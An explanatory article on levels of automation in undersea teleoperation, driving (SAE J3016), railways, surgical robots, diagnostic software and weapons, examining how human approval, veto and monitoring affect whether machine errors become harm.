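# Levels of automation in driving and other systems, and how acting without human approval changes the risk of errors

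## What a level of automation measures

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, and it comes in degrees. A thermostat runs a boiler with nobody watching. A navigation app proposes a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An autopilot holds an aircraft on its heading while two pilots monitor it, ready to take over. A *level of automation* is a rank on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. The best-known scale today is probably the one for cars, which has six levels, but the idea is older and came from the remote control of undersea vehicles. It is now also applied to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as editing files or making payments. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace their levels for these agents back to the undersea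 work of 1978 and a revision of 2000.

The scales matter for safety because they record whether a person has a say before the machine acts. A person who must approve each decision may stop a wrong one before it takes effect, whereas a machine that needs no approval acts on it directly. How much worse that makes the outcome depends on several things, which people don't usually distinguish when they talk about a machine "making a mistake".

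### From prediction to harm

A self-driving car approaches a dark patch on the road at dusk. Its software classifies the patch as a shadow. This is a *prediction*, which engineers use to mean a machine's estimate of the present as well as the future. The software then chooses to keep going. This is a *decision*, the selection of one course from those open to the machine, including doing nothing. The car then keeps going. This is the *action*, the carrying out of the decision in the world outside the machine.

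The steps usually follow one another so fast that they look like one event, but one can happen without the next. A weather model makes predictions but no decisions. The same prediction can also support opposite decisions. If driving software calculates a 95 per cent chance that an object ahead is a shadow, braking may still be the right decision, because there may be a 5 per cent chance that it is a person. A decision does not always lead to an action either, because a driver may overrule it or the brakes may fail.

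An *error* is a wrong prediction or a wrong decision. A prediction is wrong if it does not fit the facts. A decision is wrong if the facts called for a different one, whether because the prediction was wrong or because the choice was bad despite a correct prediction. *Harm* is damage to people, property or other things that people value. Suppose the dark patch is a man in a black coat who has fallen. The software makes an error as soon as it classifies him as a shadow, but he may escape harm if he gets up in time, or if a passenger shouts and the driver brakes. If the patch is a sheet of plastic, the prediction is still wrong, but the car rolls over it without harm. Harm can also occur without error, as when a child runs out from behind a van too late for any brakes to stop the car.

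The number of errors a machine makes is a different quantity from the harm each error causes. A person who reviews the machine's decisions one at a time doesn't change its error rate, but can stop some errors from becoming actions. The levels of automation largely describe how much opportunity the reviewer has to do that.

### The ten levels of 1978

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his student William Verplank worked on teleoperators, which are vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators might search the seabed and recover objects from it with more or less help from a computer. A robot that did the whole job alone was appealing, but they judged that neither the devices nor the understanding to build one yet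 existed, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). They were interested in the systems between fully manual control and that robot. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2016) explains that most people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not, and that he and Verplank created their scale of automation levels to counter that view. They did not intend the scale as a guide to design.

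The original table ran to three pages. Nearly everyone who cites it uses a condensed ten-line list from 2000, which the table below paraphrases.

| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Picks one and carries it out |
| 3 | Cuts the list down to a few | Picks one and carries it out |
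| 4 | Recommends a single option | Follows the recommendation or ignores it |
| 5 | Selects an option and carries it out once the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Announces its selection, waits a limited time, then carries it out | Can stop it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Carries out its selection and always reports it | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Carries out its selection and reports it on request | Learns of it by asking |
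| 9 | Carries out its selection and reports it only if its program selects that too | Learns of it if the machine reports |
| 10 | Selects and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4 the machine only advises. At level 5 it does the work, but only after a person approves each decision. At level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the decision. From level 7 upwards the person has no say before the action, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out. The same wrong decision therefore leads to the same action at the same moment at levels 7, 8 and 9. Any report comes too late to prevent that error, but it can help somebody repair the damage or prevent the next one.

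In PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an encyclopaedia page for oil and gas engineers, the computer performs its chosen action "if human approves" at level 5 and "unless human disapproves" at level 6. The wording changes little, but if the person doesn't respond because they are busy, asleep or out of the room, a level 5 machine does nothing, while a level 6 machine goes ahead.

Versions of the scale differ in their number of levels and in what the lowest level describes. PetroWiki's has eight levels, and *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for air traffic controllers and pilots, gives nine. At the lowest level of the condensed list, the computer offers no assistance. In the wording reproduced by Designing Buildings, a construction-industry reference site, the person does the task and then turns it over to the computer to implement. The condensed list, PetroWiki's version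 and Sheridan's 2014 version all put approval at level 5 and veto at level 6. Of the boundaries between levels, this one varies least across versions and matters most for the consequences of errors.

The condensed list also dropped the title of Sheridan and Verplank's table, which, as Johnson and colleagues point out, described levels of automation for "a single elemental decisive step". A level therefore applies to one kind of decision, and a machine that makes many kinds has a level for each. Some cars, for example, propose a lane change and wait for the driver to tap the indicator, which is level 5, but brake before a collision without asking. It would be a mistake to call such a car "a level 5 machine" or "a level 7 machine" on this scale.

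A level of automation measures how much a system is permitted to do without human approval, not how skilled it is. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is how much a machine can do without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. A surgical planning program that could plan an entire operation faultlessly would still be at level 5 if a surgeon had to approve the plan, while a thermostat, one of the simplest control devices, acts all winter without approval. The level also doesn't measure what is at stake, so Liu and colleagues, who want to grade the risk of an AI agent, score its autonomy, the reversibility of its actions, and the number of people they could affect on separate lines of their rubric.

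### Four stages, each with its own level

All ten levels concern choosing an action and carrying it out. They leave open how the machine came by the information on which it chose. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens filled this gap in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They started from a simple model of how people handle information (sense something, make sense of it, decide, respond) and matched each part to a job that a machine could take over:

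- *acquiring information*: sensing and recording data;
- *analysing information*: drawing inferences from the data;
- *choosing an action*: selecting among the alternatives;
- *carrying it out*: executing the choice.

In the terms used above, analysis normally produces a prediction, choice produces a decision, and the last stage is the action.

An example from intensive care shows how the stages fit together. Suppose a patient who has just had surgery is receiving noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, from an infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a vein at a set rate. A fluid-filled tube connects one of the patient's arteries to a pressure sensor beside the bed. A monitor reads the sensor continuously, filters out brief jolts, and sounds an alarm when the average pressure drops below 65 millimetres of mercury. So far the system has only acquired information and called attention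 to it. In the analysis stage, software combines the reading with the heart rate and the trend of the past hour, and predicts that the patient's pressure will keep falling. The software then chooses an action: it compares leaving the dose alone with raising it, and selects an increase from 4 to 6 millilitres an hour. Finally, the pump carries out the action by speeding up its motor, which gives the patient more of the drug.

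A hospital can automate these stages to different degrees. In one ward, the machine may only sound the alarm, leaving a nurse to work out the cause, choose a dose and enter it. In another, the software may analyse the data and propose a dose, but the pump waits for the nurse to confirm it. This is high automation in the first two stages and level 5 in the third. A third ward may let the pump adjust the dose itself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also allowed for levels that change during operation, so a ward could require a nurse's approval by day and offer only a veto on a short-staffed night.

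Suppose a porter lowers the bed by 40 centimetres but the sensor stays where it was on its pole. The sensor is now well above the patient's heart, so it reads about 30 millimetres of mercury too low, and the screen shows 50 when the patient's true pressure is a healthy 80. The alarm sounds, and the software predicts a dangerous fall and selects a higher dose. The reading, alarm, prediction and dose selection are all wrong, but none of them has affected the patient yet.

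In the closed-loop ward, the pump raises the dose until the reading returns to its target, say 70, by which time the true pressure is near 100. Many patients would be unharmed, but one with a freshly stitched artery might bleed. In the ward with approval, the nurse may look at the patient, see what has happened and refuse. But a nurse at a desk down the corridor may see only a pressure of 50 and a proposal to raise the dose, which is the right response to those figures. Approval at the third stage is only as good as the information the approver receives from the first two. Johnson and colleagues raise a related doubt about machines that fetch options for a person to choose from: if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to learn of them, it is far from clear that the person has more power than the machine.

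The reverse accident is more troubling. Somebody raises the bed, and the sensor reads 30 too high. When the patient's pressure falls to 50, the screen shows 80, so no alarm sounds and the software proposes no change. The nurse must approve every change of dose, but here there is nothing to approve. Per-decision approval covers only the decisions a machine submits, and machines rarely submit a decision to carry on as before. The self-driving car that misclassified a man as a shadow also carried on as before.

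Rating each stage separately also means that two systems can't always be ranked by overall automation. If one program diagnoses alone and leaves the treatment to a doctor, while another takes the doctor's diagnosis and starts the treatment itself, the first is more automated in diagnosis and the second in treatment. The last two stages deserve closer attention when studying how errors reach the patient, because a wrong prediction is either stopped or acted on there.

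### Approval, veto and monitoring

Johnson and colleagues list the elements from which Sheridan and Verplank built their original table: a party can request options, get them, select an action, approve it, start it, and tell the other party about it. The list is useful because it separates selecting an action from starting it, and a person can intervene between those two steps in two ways.

*Per-decision approval* is a rule that a person must agree to each specific decision before the machine carries it out. A manager who approves a piece of software when the company buys it has not given per-decision approval. Neither has a user who ticks "always allow", because they have approved a whole class of future decisions without seeing them.

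With a *veto*, the machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time. The person can still intervene before the action, but doing nothing now allows it. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 6 in the original table calls for a person who can stop the computer, yet the table's list of functions doesn't include "stop". A designer who followed the level literally would build a system that announces its action but gives the person no way to stop it.

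*Monitoring* is watching a machine that is already acting, with the power to take over or correct it, as the driver of a self-steering car does. None of the ten levels quite fits this role, because each describes a single step and the monitor faces a continuous series of them. The car makes each small turn of the wheel without the driver's approval, and a driver who grabs the wheel can change only the later turns. The popular phrase "human on the loop" blurs the distinction between monitoring and a veto. Liu and colleagues use it for an agent that acts while a human can intervene, which would cover both, although only a veto can prevent the first wrong action.

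Monitoring also depends on whether the person knows what the machine is doing, which a display does not guarantee. Sheridan cites the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. During the approach, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the automatic throttle switched to a mode in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer were all in a position to see the change, but according to the accident report that Sheridan quotes, none of them noted it. The aircraft slowed and struck the seawall short of the runway.

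You cannot infer how many errors human approval prevents from the rule that requires it. Suppose a nurse confirms every dose change on a pump as soon as it appears, two hundred in a night, without reading any. This is per-decision approval, because the pump cannot make a change until she agrees to it, and she could refuse any of them. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer stops before they take effect. Out of *E* errors, (1 − *c*)*E* get through. The nurse's catch rate is zero, so all of them get through, just as if the pump had acted alone. Lawmakers often assume that requiring approval will reduce errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls this "the MABA-MABA trap", after a 1951 list of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers add a human to make up for something an algorithm does badly, and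 overlook that people and machines behave differently together than they do apart.

If the nurse installs a script that presses the button for her, no person approves any particular dose. The ward has then moved from level 5 to level 7 or higher, regardless of its written procedure.

A veto with too short a window calls for a different verdict. Suppose that the pump announces each change and waits half a second. Formally the machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time. But to use a veto, a person has to notice the announcement, understand the situation, decide, and operate the control, so the window *W* has to satisfy

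*W* ≥ *t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop).

Some designers would like air traffic controllers to step in only when software detects a possible collision. Sheridan similarly asks them whether the controller will have time to drop an unrelated task, take in the situation, make a decision and get a message to the aircraft. Half a second is too short even to drop the other task. The Patriot air-defence missile system, in its automatic operation, gives its operator about fifteen seconds to veto a launch. That is ample time to press a button, but whether it is enough to tell a friendly aircraft from an incoming missile depends on what the operator can see.

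If no competent and attentive person could use the window, the arrangement is better classed with level 7, where the machine acts and the person finds out afterward. The nurse who approves everything also lets every error through, but her case is different because she could have refused, and a more careful nurse in her place might catch more errors. Replacing the person would not help when the window is only half a second, so whoever set the timer would have to change it.

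There is no sharp cutoff between a veto period that is long enough to use and one that is too short, because people differ. Sheridan notes that some take much longer than average to grasp a situation and act, especially under stress, and that recovering control can take far longer than designers expect. Anyone who promises a veto should therefore say who can use it in time, for example nineteen out of twenty trained staff midway through a normal shift. The original 1978 scale came closer to requiring this than the 2000 version that people copy. At level 6, the original has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the later version allows only "a restricted time to veto".

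## The six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards for vehicles, first published its scale of driving automation in January 2014 as document J3016. The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a machine can drive wherever a competent person could. SAE prepared the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the same text under the same title.

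SAE's six levels describe who does which part of a continuous activity, while Sheridan and Verplank's ten apply to single decisions, so the numbers on the two scales don't correspond. For example, the older scale's level 5 requires a person's approval, but a car at SAE's Level 5 needs no person. SAE capitalizes "Level", which helps distinguish the two scales.

### The terms behind the scale

SAE calls the work of driving the *dynamic driving task*. It covers everything a driver does in real time, and the ISO text divides it into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn or gestures. Deciding to overtake a lorry is part of the task, and so is correcting the steering in a gust of wind. Choosing a destination and a departure time falls outside it, so no Level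 covers those decisions.

SAE groups monitoring and responding together as "object and event detection and response". This can be called "watching the road" for short, as long as the phrase includes braking for a child as well as seeing her.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving feature, including the roads, weather, speeds and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A domain's limits can be less clear-cut. SAE also describes a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the paint has worn away for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using a digital map and following the car in front. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it prompts the person to take over.

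*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or the car leaves its domain. A person who performs the fallback may continue driving manually. Otherwise, the person or the system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, which the ISO text defines as "a stable, stopped condition". "Minimal" means as low as the circumstances allow. A car with a failed sensor may be able to pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, but a car with a worse fault may only be able to stop in its lane.

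### Four questions that fix the Level

The first distinction is who steers and controls speed. If the driver does both, the car is at Level 0. If a system does one of them continuously, the car is at Level 1, and if it does both at once, the car is at least at Level 2. A system counts only if it also responds to what happens around it. Conventional cruise control leaves the car at Level 0 because it holds 110 kilometres an hour whether or not there is a lorry ahead. Adaptive cruise control slows down behind the lorry, so it counts as Level 1.

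A Level 2 system monitors the road enough to follow a lane or a lorry, but the driver has to cover events that it cannot recognise or respond to. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the driver of a Level 2 car must be ready to act without notice, for example if something falls off the truck ahead. At Level 3 and above, the system does all the monitoring and responding within its domain. SAE marks this difference by calling Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving".

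At Level 3, a person handles the fallback. SAE calls this person the *fallback-ready user*, who need not watch the road but must respond when the system prompts them or when something has obviously broken. SAE compares this readiness to hearing a telephone ring without having listened for it. Wendling says that the vehicle has to manage anything urgent itself and transfer control afterwards. Under the definitions, it should keep driving for at least several seconds after it prompts the user to take over. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds.

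A Level 3 car may sometimes perform the fallback itself. For example, it may pull over and stop if its system fails beside a clear shoulder, but it may need the person to take over if the same failure occurs on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help whenever it needs to, even if its passenger is asleep.

A Level 4 system can drive only within a limited domain, perhaps one city or motorways in dry weather. A Level 5 system can drive on any road, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. It may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible person would.

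The answers give the whole scale:

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who handles the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver, with limited help | Driver | Limited |
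| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Levels apply to individual features, not to whole cars. The same car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway steering at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and self-parking at Level 4. At any moment, the car operates at the Level of the feature in use.

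### From 2014 to the current edition

SAE International largely adopted the levels set out in a 2013 report by the German Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. It added the top level, full driving automation. One stated aim in *Automated Driving*, the SAE leaflet that introduced the scale, was to explain what role, if any, the driver has at each level.

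The 2014 edition used the term "driving modes" for situations such as merging onto a motorway or crawling through a traffic jam. SAE International's 2016 edition kept the names and numbers of the Levels but mostly replaced that term with "operational design domain", because a domain can also include weather, geography and time of day. A third edition followed in June 2018. That year SAE and ISO set up a joint working group, which produced the fourth edition in April 2021. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, its main changes included a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for people who help a car from a distance. The edition distinguished *remote assistance* from *remote driving*, which Wendling called one of the most difficult issues the group dealt with.

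*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how, over ten years, the standard went from defining technical terms to also covering the human roles. Another revision is under way. DIN, the German standards institute, says the project began in August 2023. In September 2026, the catalogue of BSI, the British standards body, still listed ISO and SAE's 2021 edition as current and under review.

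### Where current vehicles fall

General Motors' Super Cruise is a Level 2 system, although it steers, controls speed and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. As Wendling told SAE International, it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. If the driver looks away for too long, the system turns itself off. She also placed Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2 because the driver has to keep watching the road.

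The best-known Level 3 system has been Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. German regulators approved it in December 2021 for heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour. In those conditions, the person in the driver's seat could watch a film but had to take over when prompted. Drive Pilot closely fits the "traffic jam chauffeur" example on SAE's public chart, printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

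The chart's examples for Level 4 include a "local driverless taxi". Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. They are Level 4 rather than Level 5 because they serve only certain areas. SAE objects to the phrase "full automation" for a vehicle that cannot leave one city centre.

### Cases that test the definitions

SAE International's levels describe the role that a car's design gives a person, not what the person actually does. If a driver switches on a Level 2 feature on the motorway and starts answering messages, the car is still at Level 2 and he is still the driver, even though nobody is watching the road properly. Likewise, a fallback-ready user who falls asleep in a Level 3 car keeps that role while failing to perform it. Calling the first car Level 4 would credit it with abilities it lacks, because it can't recognise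 everything on the road and may not be able to stop safely by itself.

Some drivers stop supervising the car. Wendling recalls that some Tesla owners hung a counterweight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checked for their hands, and some left the driver's seat. The automation level doesn't indicate how often ordinary drivers miss problems they should catch, so experiments have to measure that.

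Conversely, a Level 4 car may have a person watching the road. Companies often test a future robotaxi with a trained employee behind the wheel, whose only job is to watch the road and brake if necessary. SAE International still classes the feature as Level 4 because its makers intend it to operate at that level. Since a Level 2 car may have nobody watching, an investigator can't tell from the level alone whether a person could have caught a particular error, and has to find out who was watching at the time.

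Level 4 cars sometimes need remote assistance, which is help from a person elsewhere. In one of SAE's examples, a car detects an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over, and stops. A person in a control room looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving, so it remains at Level 4.

Wendling describes a harder case, in which a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane and the car would have to cross a double yellow line to get past. She classes the car as Level 4 if a person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre, and as Level 3 if the person takes over with a joystick. The standard is a little more lenient than her rule suggests. In one of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle develops a fault and parks itself at the side of a campus road, and a remote driver then drives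 it back to its yard. The vehicle stays at Level 4 because it reached safety without the remote driver. A car that relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3, even if it needs that person only occasionally.

SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking off its scale because the system intervenes only briefly and does not perform any part of driving on a sustained basis. It brakes when it predicts a collision, then returns the car to the driver. A car with this system and no other automation is at Level 0, "No Driving Automation", but the system can still make an error that takes effect without human approval. If it mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a stationary lorry, it may brake hard in fast traffic, and the driver behind may have little time to react. At Levels 3 to 5, emergency braking is part of what the driving system does.

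A missing steering wheel is also a poor guide to a car's level. In SAE's chart, a local driverless taxi may or may not have a wheel and pedals. Without them, nobody on board can take over in the usual way, but if the car can drive only in one district, it is Level 4 rather than Level 5. It could even be Level 3. In 2016 SAE reserved the category of vehicles built to run without a driver on board for Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition also allows Level 3 vehicles in that category if a remote person is ready to perform the fallback. A Level 5 car could have a steering wheel for an owner who enjoys driving, though Wendling called that a hypothetical vehicle in 2021.

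### No Level for approval

No level on this scale requires a person to approve the car's decisions one at a time. At Level 0 the driver makes the decisions herself, and from Level 1 upwards the system carries out its share of them directly. Under SAE's definitions, the driver's role at Levels 1 and 2 is to "supervise", which includes responding to "inappropriate actions taken by the feature". In SAE's example, a driver brakes when she notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a bend, so she corrects the error only after the car has come too close.

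Even at Level 2, the driver is monitoring the car, which acts first, and she corrects it afterwards. She has to correct a mistake before it causes harm, and she may have several seconds to do so on an empty road but only a fraction of a second beside a concrete barrier.

When the software classifies the fallen man as a shadow, this protection depends on the Level. At Level 2 the car keeps going, but the driver should be watching the road and may brake. At Level 3 the car also keeps going, and the person may be watching a film, as Level 3 permits. The system does not alert her to take over because it has not detected a problem. At Level 4 there may be nobody in the car.

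The step from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore removes the human monitoring that could catch errors the system does not detect. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the person's duty to respond when the system has recognised a problem, or when she can feel one herself, as with a burst tyre. A move from Level 2 to Level 4 removes both, but it does not remove the need for a person to approve each decision, because Level 2 never required that.

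Some features require the driver's approval, such as lane changes that start only after she taps the indicator, but a car's SAE level doesn't depend on whether approval is required. If a software update lets the car change lanes unprompted, the driver no longer approves each change, yet the car stays at Level 2 as long as she still has to watch the road.

Switching the system on does not amount to approving each action, because it covers a whole stretch of driving in advance. A parking feature that SAE International classes as Level 2 comes closer to approval. The driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the car's path, she lets go and the car stops. Stopping unless she holds the button is the safer default, but she still does not see or approve each movement before the car makes it.

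The empty bag example is the closest the standard comes to per-decision approval. The car stops, a person examines the situation, and the car proceeds only after she agrees. But the car requests help only because its software has classified the object as a possible obstacle. If the same software had confidently classified a fallen man as an empty bag, the car would not have stopped or requested help. SAE defines remote assistance as help when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, so a person reviews only decisions the system identifies as difficult, which leaves out its confident errors.

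Comparing Level 2 cars with Level 4 cars can provide evidence about the value of having a driver monitor the car. Neither level includes an approval step, so the comparison cannot show the effect of removing one.

### Capability, safety and the critics

SAE International calls the Levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", which means that the numbers are labels and do not rank merit or sophistication, although people often read them as grades. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers that keep everyone else out. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology than these shuttles because its domain is much harder.

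A Level also does not indicate how safe a feature is. SAE says a feature may fall short of Level 4 because it sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback, but that it would be wrong to conclude from this that the feature is unsafe. Crash data are needed to determine whether robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. J3016 sets no minimum performance and includes no crash test; safety requirements come from regulators. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports the formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, and China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China released its own mandatory national safety standard in August 2026.

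Much of the criticism concerns the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. S&P Global, a market research firm, calls the standard nebulous about this step and says it has caused consternation among manufacturers, governments and insurers. Suppliers have invented "Level 2-Plus" for systems that seem to fall in between. Wendling replied, "There are no in-betweens!" A person either has to keep watching the road or does not, so a system that usually drives well but sometimes makes mistakes that the driver must catch is Level 2.

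This definition is clear but hard to apply from outside, because a Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may handle an ordinary motorway journey in exactly the same way. SAE accepts that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's Level. The manufacturer assigns it, according to what the feature is meant to do. Wendling argues that a company which passed off a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability and that its competitors would expose it. Those risks would discourage companies from claiming too high a Level, but would do much less to stop a company from labelling a very capable feature Level 2 and leaving the driver to watch for its rare mistakes.

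Critics also find the scale confusing for the public. In SAE Update (2022), Niedermeyer of PAVE, a group that explains automated vehicles to the public, imagines outsiders asking why "nerds" quibble over words that all sound the same. Wendling answers that J3016 is an engineering document and that SAE offers a simplified chart for everyone else. But the document's own guiding principles include being useful in law, the media and public discourse, so public confusion is a fair complaint. The most important distinction is the watching and responding that separate Level 2 from Level 3, and Wendling admits that her committee could not find a correct way to draw it in the chart.

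The numbering causes some of the trouble. SAE denies that the Levels form a hierarchy of merit, yet it lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among the improvements it made to the German scheme. Both can be true if the progression is in how much of the driving the system takes over, but readers who see numbers from 0 to 5 will naturally suppose that the cars also get better. Wendling defends the scale more broadly as a convention that could have been different, and says people couldn't have these arguments without its vocabulary, which is a stronger defence of the terms than of the numbers.

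SAE also concedes that J3016 combines the system's role and the conditions in which it works in a single scale for simplicity, although the two are separate. The standard recommends stating both, as in "Level 4, at low speed, in designated city centres". "Level 4" alone could describe a robotaxi or a car that parks itself.

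## Scales in other fields, and doubts about ranking systems by level

SAE has no level for systems that need a person's approval before acting, but several other fields classify machines partly by whether they need it. The level at which approval is no longer required has a different number or name on almost every scale, and on some scales it depends on the type of decision.

### Trains

Railways use *grades of automation* (GoA). At GoA1 a driver runs the train, and equipment partly supervises the speed. At GoA2 a driver stays in the cab, but the train drives itself from one stop to the next. GoA3 trains have an attendant but no driver, and GoA4 trains run without operating staff on board. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail safety regulator, also lists GoA0, in which a driver runs the train by sight.

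Each grade is shorthand for a long table that assigns every job on the railway to a person or a system. The table in *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023), by EUG, a group of European railways, has more than twenty rows, though its GoA3 and GoA4 columns are still provisional. From GoA2 upwards, the train controls its own speed between stops and nobody approves its braking. The driver or platform staff help check that it is safe to depart at GoA2, an attendant may help at GoA3, and the system always checks alone only at GoA4. In the regulator's table, the system also takes over the job of avoiding people and obstacles on the track from staff at GoA3, much as it takes over watching the road at SAE's Level 3.

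The two tables disagree in several places. For example, the Office of Rail and Road assigns acceleration and braking to staff at GoA2, while EUG assigns them to the machine. The regulator may be listing who is responsible for a task rather than who does it, since its key allows technical systems to do work for which staff are responsible.

On European main lines, an automatic protection system called ETCS authorises the train to move and enforces its speed limit at all four of EUG's grades, whether a person or software is driving. EUG assigns safety requirements to ETCS and other systems instead of the driving software, which it doesn't class as safety-critical. Removing human approval therefore does not have to leave an error unchecked, because ETCS still stops the driving software from going too fast.

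Even at GoA4, a person has to approve some decisions. If obstacle detection stops an unattended train, the Office of Rail and Road wants the train to stay where it is until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. As in SAE's example of the empty bag, this check happens only if the equipment has detected something.

London's Docklands Light Railway opened in 1987, before the grades existed. The regulator classifies it as nominally GoA3 but says it could technically run at GoA4. Unattended metros are now common. RATP Dev, a Paris-based operator, counts more than 2,300 kilometres of GoA4 line worldwide, according to Railway PRO's *Study*.

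### Surgical robots

The usual scale for surgical robots, which *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* credits to Yang and colleagues, has six levels. They are no autonomy (Level 0), robot assistance (Level 1), task autonomy (Level 2), conditional autonomy (Level 3), high autonomy (Level 4) and Level 5, at which the robot operates alone. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this scale to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. About 86 per cent of cleared robots are at Level 1 and 6 per cent at Level 3, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*. The best-known robot, da Vinci, is at Level 1 because the surgeon controls every movement of its instruments from a console.

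Definitions differ on whether a Level 3 medical robot needs a person's approval before it acts. *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System* describes a Level 3 robot that works out a strategy, and a person must approve it or choose among the options. Under this definition, approval ends at Level 4, where the robot performs the task under a doctor's supervision. The thoracic surgery review describes a Level 3 robot as one that performs entire tasks by itself while the surgeon oversees it and can intervene, so monitoring has already replaced approval at that level.

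The colonoscope researchers then adapted the scale for their own experiment, in which a robot steered a flexible camera through a model of the bowel. They classed a run as Level 4 if the robot got through unaided, and as Level 3 if a person had to help it past a spot where its software couldn't determine the next move. The same design could be classed at either level, depending on the run. This conflicts with SAE's rule that a level describes the role a design gives to a person.

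Papers also disagree about whether any Level 4 robots are in use. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* lists none in clinical practice. *Surgery 4.0* counts laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling as Level 4, because the machine cuts in a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises. In bone milling, though, the surgeon first validates the plan. The cutting alone might qualify as Level 4, but the operation as a whole looks lower, especially since the palpation paper's Level 4 robot both plans and carries out the sequence.

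### Diagnostic software

For diagnostic software, the closest equivalent to SAE's scale may be a classification that the American Medical Association attached to its 2022 billing codes, although no numbered scale in this field has the same standing. *Assistive* software picks out relevant data and *augmentative* software analyses or measures them, but a doctor interprets the result in both cases. *Autonomous* software draws its own conclusion, and the association divides it into three levels. At level I, a doctor must act before the conclusion has any effect. At levels II and III, the software starts the diagnosis or treatment without a doctor's approval. Level II gives the doctor an opportunity to override it, while at level III the doctor has to take the initiative to contest it.

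LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in 2018 under the name IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Without a specialist reading the images, it recommends either referring the patient or testing again in a year. Nobody approves the diagnosis, but a person still has to make the referral and might question a false alarm. If the software misses the disease, the patient goes home and there is no referral for anyone to question.

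### Weapons

People who debate autonomous weapons usually distinguish three levels of human control. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon may find a target but attacks only when the person orders it to. With a person *on the loop*, it attacks by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With a person *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once it is running. From "on the loop" onward, a person no longer approves each attack. That phrase covers both a veto and monitoring.

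A weapon's level of automation can change when its operator changes a setting. A Patriot missile battery can require an order for every launch, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic operation, it launches unless the operator vetoes the launch in time.

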